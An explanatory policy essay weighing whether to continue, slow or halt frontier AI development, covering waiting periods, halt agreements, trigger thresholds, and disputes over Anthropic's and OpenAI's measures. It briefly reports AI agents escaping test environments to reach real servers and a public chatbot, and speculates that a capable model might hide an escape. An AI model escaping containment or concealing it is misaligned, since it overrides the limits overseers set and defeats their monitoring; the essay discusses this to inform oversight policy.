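The economist Charles Jones weighs extinction against income in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People choose how many years, T, to run it before they switch it off and keep the gains. They maximise

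e^(−0.01T) × u

which is the chance of surviving multiplied by the value of life at the income they have reached. Suppose a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption, and each doubling of income adds the same amount to the value of life. Then u = 6 + 0.1T and the best choice is 40 years. Incomes end up 55 times higher, and people have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, so that u = 7 − e^(−0.1T), they stop after four and a half years and accept a risk of about 4%.

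Jones found that people should accept much larger risks if AI also lengthens lives, since extra years don't lose their value the way extra income does. But the yearly risk in his example is the same whatever anyone does, so it can't show what a delay for safety research would be worth.

Rivals are another reason to continue. If a company stops and its closest competitor is three months behind, the dangerous system arrives about three months later, built by a company that chose not to stop. Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries, saying that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. The argument is weaker if rivals can copy the leader. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a Superhuman AI Researcher, and maybe the model itself. In that case, a country that hurries to stay ahead also helps its rival catch up sooner.

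Developers also learn from the systems they run. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today), reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had escaped from misconfigured test environments and reached real servers. The two companies affected hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. It is hard to see how anyone would have found those weaknesses without running capable models. But developers can learn this way only while people can recover from the failures, and supporters of a halt doubt that people will always be able to.

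### The case for slowing

Supporters of pacing want more time for safety work without giving up the benefits of AI or a lead over rivals. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it changed its mind. He worries most about AI that builds its successor without any human involvement or understanding. He proposes a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A regulator could extend the period. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

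The wait interrupts the feedback loop at the point where a new model starts to speed up research. It also gives staff time to study each model before it influences the next one, and the company can still sell the model in the meantime. The AI Futures Project modelled how much the wait would delay development.

| Waiting period | Median delay to the Superhuman AI Researcher | Median delay to TED-AI |
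|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are very uncertain and assume, generously, that the rule applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland supports the idea but would make the wait longer, and is more enthusiastic than Amodei about capping the computing power that companies use for AI research.

Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). Even if six more generations of models remained and research stopped during every wait, the delays would total only 84 days. Research would continue during the waits, because Anthropic would keep using its older models.

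A small delay may still be useful if it makes a larger one possible. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* covers a report by Anthropic's research arm arguing that the world should keep open the option to slow or pause development. A company that has already practised holding back a model should find it easier to do so for a year. But if safety research needs many years, as Lifland believes, a few months of delay won't be enough, and the American lead over China is also far too short to provide that time.

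### The case for halting

People who want a halt think nobody has adequate safeguards or could undo a loss of control. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher (make it reliably do what people intend). Mowshowitz puts the chance of one being built in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it that year. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

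Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the most pessimistic case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, and so can't choose the goals a system ends up with. They add that engineers usually improve a technology by studying its failures, which would be impossible with a superintelligence because its first failure would kill everyone.

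People could keep using today's AI if development halted. In late 2025, MIRI researchers drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban research that leads towards superintelligence, but still allow people to use current applications that are safe. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how people used them, because the countries wouldn't trust each other.

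If other countries refused, Lifland would pause AI research at once, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing. This plan partly answers the objection about rivals, though it depends on judging correctly whether China is racing and how far behind it is.

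Häggström goes further and thinks a company should stop even if nobody follows. He imagines a driver near the Grand Canyon in fog so thick that nobody can tell where the edge is, who in his view needs to stop. He first described Amodei's proposal as slowing from 90 km/h to about 50, but after reading the second essay he changed the 50 to 85. Scott Alexander has argued against stopping alone, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have criticised his argument. If a rival is three months behind, stopping alone directly gains at most about three months, so the case for it depends mainly on whether it would persuade other companies or governments to act.

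The fog metaphor fits a forecaster who doesn't know the distance to advanced AI, but it leaves out the dangers of stopping. A halt could delay cures that AI might find for diseases, and rivals might continue development anyway. A halt also needs criteria for ending it. If nobody can say what evidence of safety would be enough, a temporary halt could easily become permanent.

### Why distance doesn't choose between them

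People can use the same estimate to support any of the three policies.

| If advanced AI is | A reason to continue | A reason to slow | A reason to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | A rival may get there first | Safety work is behind schedule | There may be no later chance to stop |
| Far | There is nothing dangerous to stop yet | Safety research has time to catch up if progress stays gradual | The main benefits weren't coming soon, so little is lost |
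| A narrow target | The search will probably fail anyway | AI may speed up the search | A lucky discovery could come without warning |

An estimate of the distance to advanced AI is more useful when compared with an estimate of the distance to making it safe. Suppose one person expects advanced AI in five years and thinks it will take three years to learn to control it. Another expects it in 30 years but thinks control will take 50. The first expects to have two years to spare, while the second expects to be 20 years short and so has much more reason to want a halt.

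Benson-Tilsen's median date for AGI is about 2075, but he still sees value in stopping development. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* lists moratoria on capabilities research among the things that might work, because he thinks alignment is really hard and that no current idea would achieve it. He also worries that when everyone expects AGI within ten years, funders neglect projects that would take 30. One of his priorities is enhancing human intelligence so that smarter people could solve alignment. That would take decades, so a long halt would be worth much more to him than to someone who expects to solve alignment in three years.

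Halting development while advanced AI is still far away wouldn't much delay a cure that superintelligence would otherwise find in 2075, if people used the time well. But it would immediately stop improvements in ordinary AI, such as better translation or medical software. Someone who expects those improvements to be the main benefits of AI for decades could reasonably think a halt would sacrifice a lot.

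The same is true if advanced AI is a narrow target that developers will probably never find. Suppose they have a 0.5% chance of finding it each year. A ten-year halt would then prevent a 5% chance of discovery, but people would lose ten years of ordinary improvements. If AI makes the search ten times as fast, though, the yearly chance could rise to 5% and the ten-year chance to 40%. So someone who opposes a halt on these grounds should check regularly whether the search is speeding up. They should also ask whether the narrow target is capable AI or safe AI, because if many designs are capable and few of those are safe, that is an argument for halting.

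Short forecasts reliably leave people less time to decide. Someone who expects advanced AI in 2028 can't spend five years finding out whether alignment is easy, as someone who expects it in 2060 could.

### Acting when nobody knows the distance

A government that waits for better evidence also has to allow for the time it takes to act. The previous section's plan, to slow for a year and then halt if necessary, assumed that a halt could begin at once. Suppose instead that arranging an international halt takes a year, and that a forecaster gives a dangerous system a 20% chance of arriving within one year and 45% within two. If governments start now, there is a 20% chance that the halt comes too late. If they watch for a year before starting, that chance rises to 45%.

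Nuclear testing suggests how long agreement can take. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and, within two months, tested the most powerful bomb ever exploded. The three countries didn't sign a treaty until August 1963, and it allowed underground tests. An informal pause can begin quickly, but it may not last long enough for negotiators to replace it with a binding agreement.

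A halt that proves unnecessary delays benefits and may make the public less willing to support another when it is needed, while a halt that comes too late may fail to prevent the development it was meant to stop. This difference favours starting slow preparations early, such as registering chips and training inspectors, even for people who don't yet want a halt. These preparations are far less burdensome than stopping, and they would allow a halt to begin sooner if the evidence became more worrying.

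A halt can also produce a jump in capability when it ends. If a milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, developers would reach the milestone in 2.9 years. Growth in training compute contributes a factor of 3.6 to that annual increase. The next table shows how the effect of a two-year halt depends on what it covers.

| What stops for two years | Effective compute available afterwards | Milestone reached in | Delay |
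|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs only | 114 times today's | 2.9 years | None |
| Larger training runs and research on algorithms | 13 times today's | 3.8 years | 11 months |
| Larger training runs, research and growth in computing power | The same as today's | 4.9 years | 2 years |

The first row understates what a halt would achieve, because researchers need some large runs to test their ideas, and developers couldn't use all the extra computing power on the first day. But it shows why a ban on large training runs alone may achieve little. Such a ban could even make things worse, since developers would jump straight to a system trained with 114 times the effective compute without having studied any systems in between. This is a good reason for MIRI's draft agreement to cover chips and research as well as training.

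Anthropic has also delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The AI Futures Project's model predicts that the six-week pause will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

### Setting a trigger

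A trigger is an agreement, made in advance, to take a specified action if some indicator reaches a certain level. It lets people postpone a costly policy without restarting the argument each time new evidence appears.

The threshold has to be well below the level that people consider dangerous, because the indicator will keep rising while they respond. If it grows exponentially, one way to set the threshold is

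threshold = danger level / (error factor × 2^(delay / doubling time))

Suppose a government decides that a 50% time horizon of 2,000 hours would be dangerous. It needs nine months to confirm a result and act on it, and it tests public models, which are six months behind companies' internal ones, so the total delay is 15 months. Because horizons double every 3.6 months and the measurements may be too low by a factor of 2.3, the government should set its threshold for public models at about 48 hours. The best public models, at 27 hours in November 2026, would reach that around February 2027.

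If the government took 18 months to act instead of nine, the threshold would have to be below nine hours, and AI would already have passed it. A slow government therefore has to act on much weaker evidence than a fast one. If progress is speeding up, the threshold should be lower still.

Lower thresholds also produce more false alarms, but combining several indicators can reduce them. For example, three indicators might each have an 80% chance of detecting a real danger in time and a 10% chance of a false alarm. If their errors are independent, acting only when at least two reach their thresholds gives a 90% chance of detection and a 3% chance of a false alarm. Acting as soon as any one reaches its threshold would raise the chance of detection to 99%, but the chance of a false alarm to 27%. Real indicators often share errors, especially when one company supplies the data for all of them,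 so the gain from combining them would be smaller.

The indicator must also change before the danger arrives. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's safety case for Opus 4.6, METR objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A trigger set at full automation would miss that period. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this partly on later evidence, such as its own tests, because it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

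### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since its previous report. AI now crosses the threshold if it doubles the pace of that research. This solves the problem with waiting for full automation, but the company has to measure a pace it can estimate only roughly.

The public report put the speed-up below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* describes a private version that was less certain. In it, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also that the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

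METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

Deciding what to do is harder when the measurement is too imprecise to show whether the threshold has been crossed. METR's later estimate was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and the threshold of 2 is well within that range. One possible rule is to treat the threshold as crossed unless Anthropic can show that it hasn't been. With errors of this size, that rule would take effect once the central estimate reached about 1.4. If critics instead had to show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, the rule would take effect only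 at about 2.5. Anthropic and its critics could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether to treat the threshold as crossed.

A trend in the estimates can be useful even when a single estimate isn't. Mowshowitz notes that published estimates of the speed-up rose from at least 1.5 in late September to about 1.7 and then to 1.9. A company waiting until it was certain the speed-up had reached 2 could have used the rising estimates to prepare. Agreeing in advance on who decides unclear cases would also help. Outsiders can't decide them now because of the redactions in METR's assessment.

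### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has paused some of its own work twice. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. The second pause was broader. On 20 September, an AI agent meant to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报.

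OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use that gave them tools. The company explained that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). It said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and run further security tests. ChatGPT remained available throughout the pause, which ended on 1 October.

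OpenAI paused because a safeguard had failed, so it didn't need to know how far away advanced AI was. This kind of trigger makes sense whether advanced AI is expected soon or much later. But it only works if someone notices the problem in time. A more capable model might hide its escape, or the first failure detected might be too serious to reverse.

The pauses also show that stopping the machines is quicker than deciding to stop them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Deciding to give that order could take months if several companies or governments had to agree. OpenAI was able to act in days because it alone chose the trigger and the conditions for resuming. For the same reason, the episode is weak evidence that companies would stop together, or that one would stay paused for a year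 while its rivals continued.

### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed limits that companies would share. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that developers should agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and should show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure the limits. Companies would track perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

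To calculate perplexity, a developer gives the model text it hasn't seen and records the probability, pᵢ, that it assigned to each word fragment that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln(pᵢ), and

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 4 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. OpenAI measures perplexity on private computer code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) says the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems when it fell to about 0.76. Those losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

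Loss summarises a broad range of abilities and doesn't run out of difficulty as ordinary tests do. Cotra called it a natural quantity to track and to base limits on. Loss also usually falls when algorithms improve, so a limit based on it can account for improvements that a cap on computing power alone would miss.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He published the company's own loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks:

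- Loss misses much of what makes models capable. Large-scale reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, brought big gains with almost no change in loss.
- A company could make its loss look worse without making its model any weaker.
- A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

The evidence for the first drawback is strong. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A trigger based on loss alone would have detected almost none of the progress between those two models.

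Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If companies' private models behaved the same way, a milestone 12 months away would take about 23 months under a cap, with a range of 16 to 34 months across that interval. Ivanov isn't sure the result carries over, especially since companies under a cap would put more effort into everything it didn't cover.

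The second drawback is that companies under a limit would want their models to look weak, whereas they normally tune them to score well on tests. Kaplan thinks it would cost a company more to fake weakness on a broad capability index, which suggests using both measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, largely accepts Kaplan's criticisms and worries most about companies gaming the measure. Kaplan still considers loss a far better measure of capability than the total computing power used in training.

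It is also unclear where the limits should go. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI learned only afterwards that models began to solve open problems at a loss of roughly 0.76. If people don't know the loss at which a model becomes dangerous, they can't set a threshold a safe distance before it. Pachocki thinks breakthroughs in the coming months could make loss fall much faster, which would leave less time to respond.

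Each company measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 may mean quite different things at two companies. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays names anyone outside the company to check the results. A shared limit would need a common test that developers couldn't train on, and someone independent to run it. Kaplan's post suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to admit evaluators from several organisations, who would monitor how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its computing power. Those figures are more directly relevant to the feedback loop than perplexity is, and the evaluators could see them before a new model reached the public.
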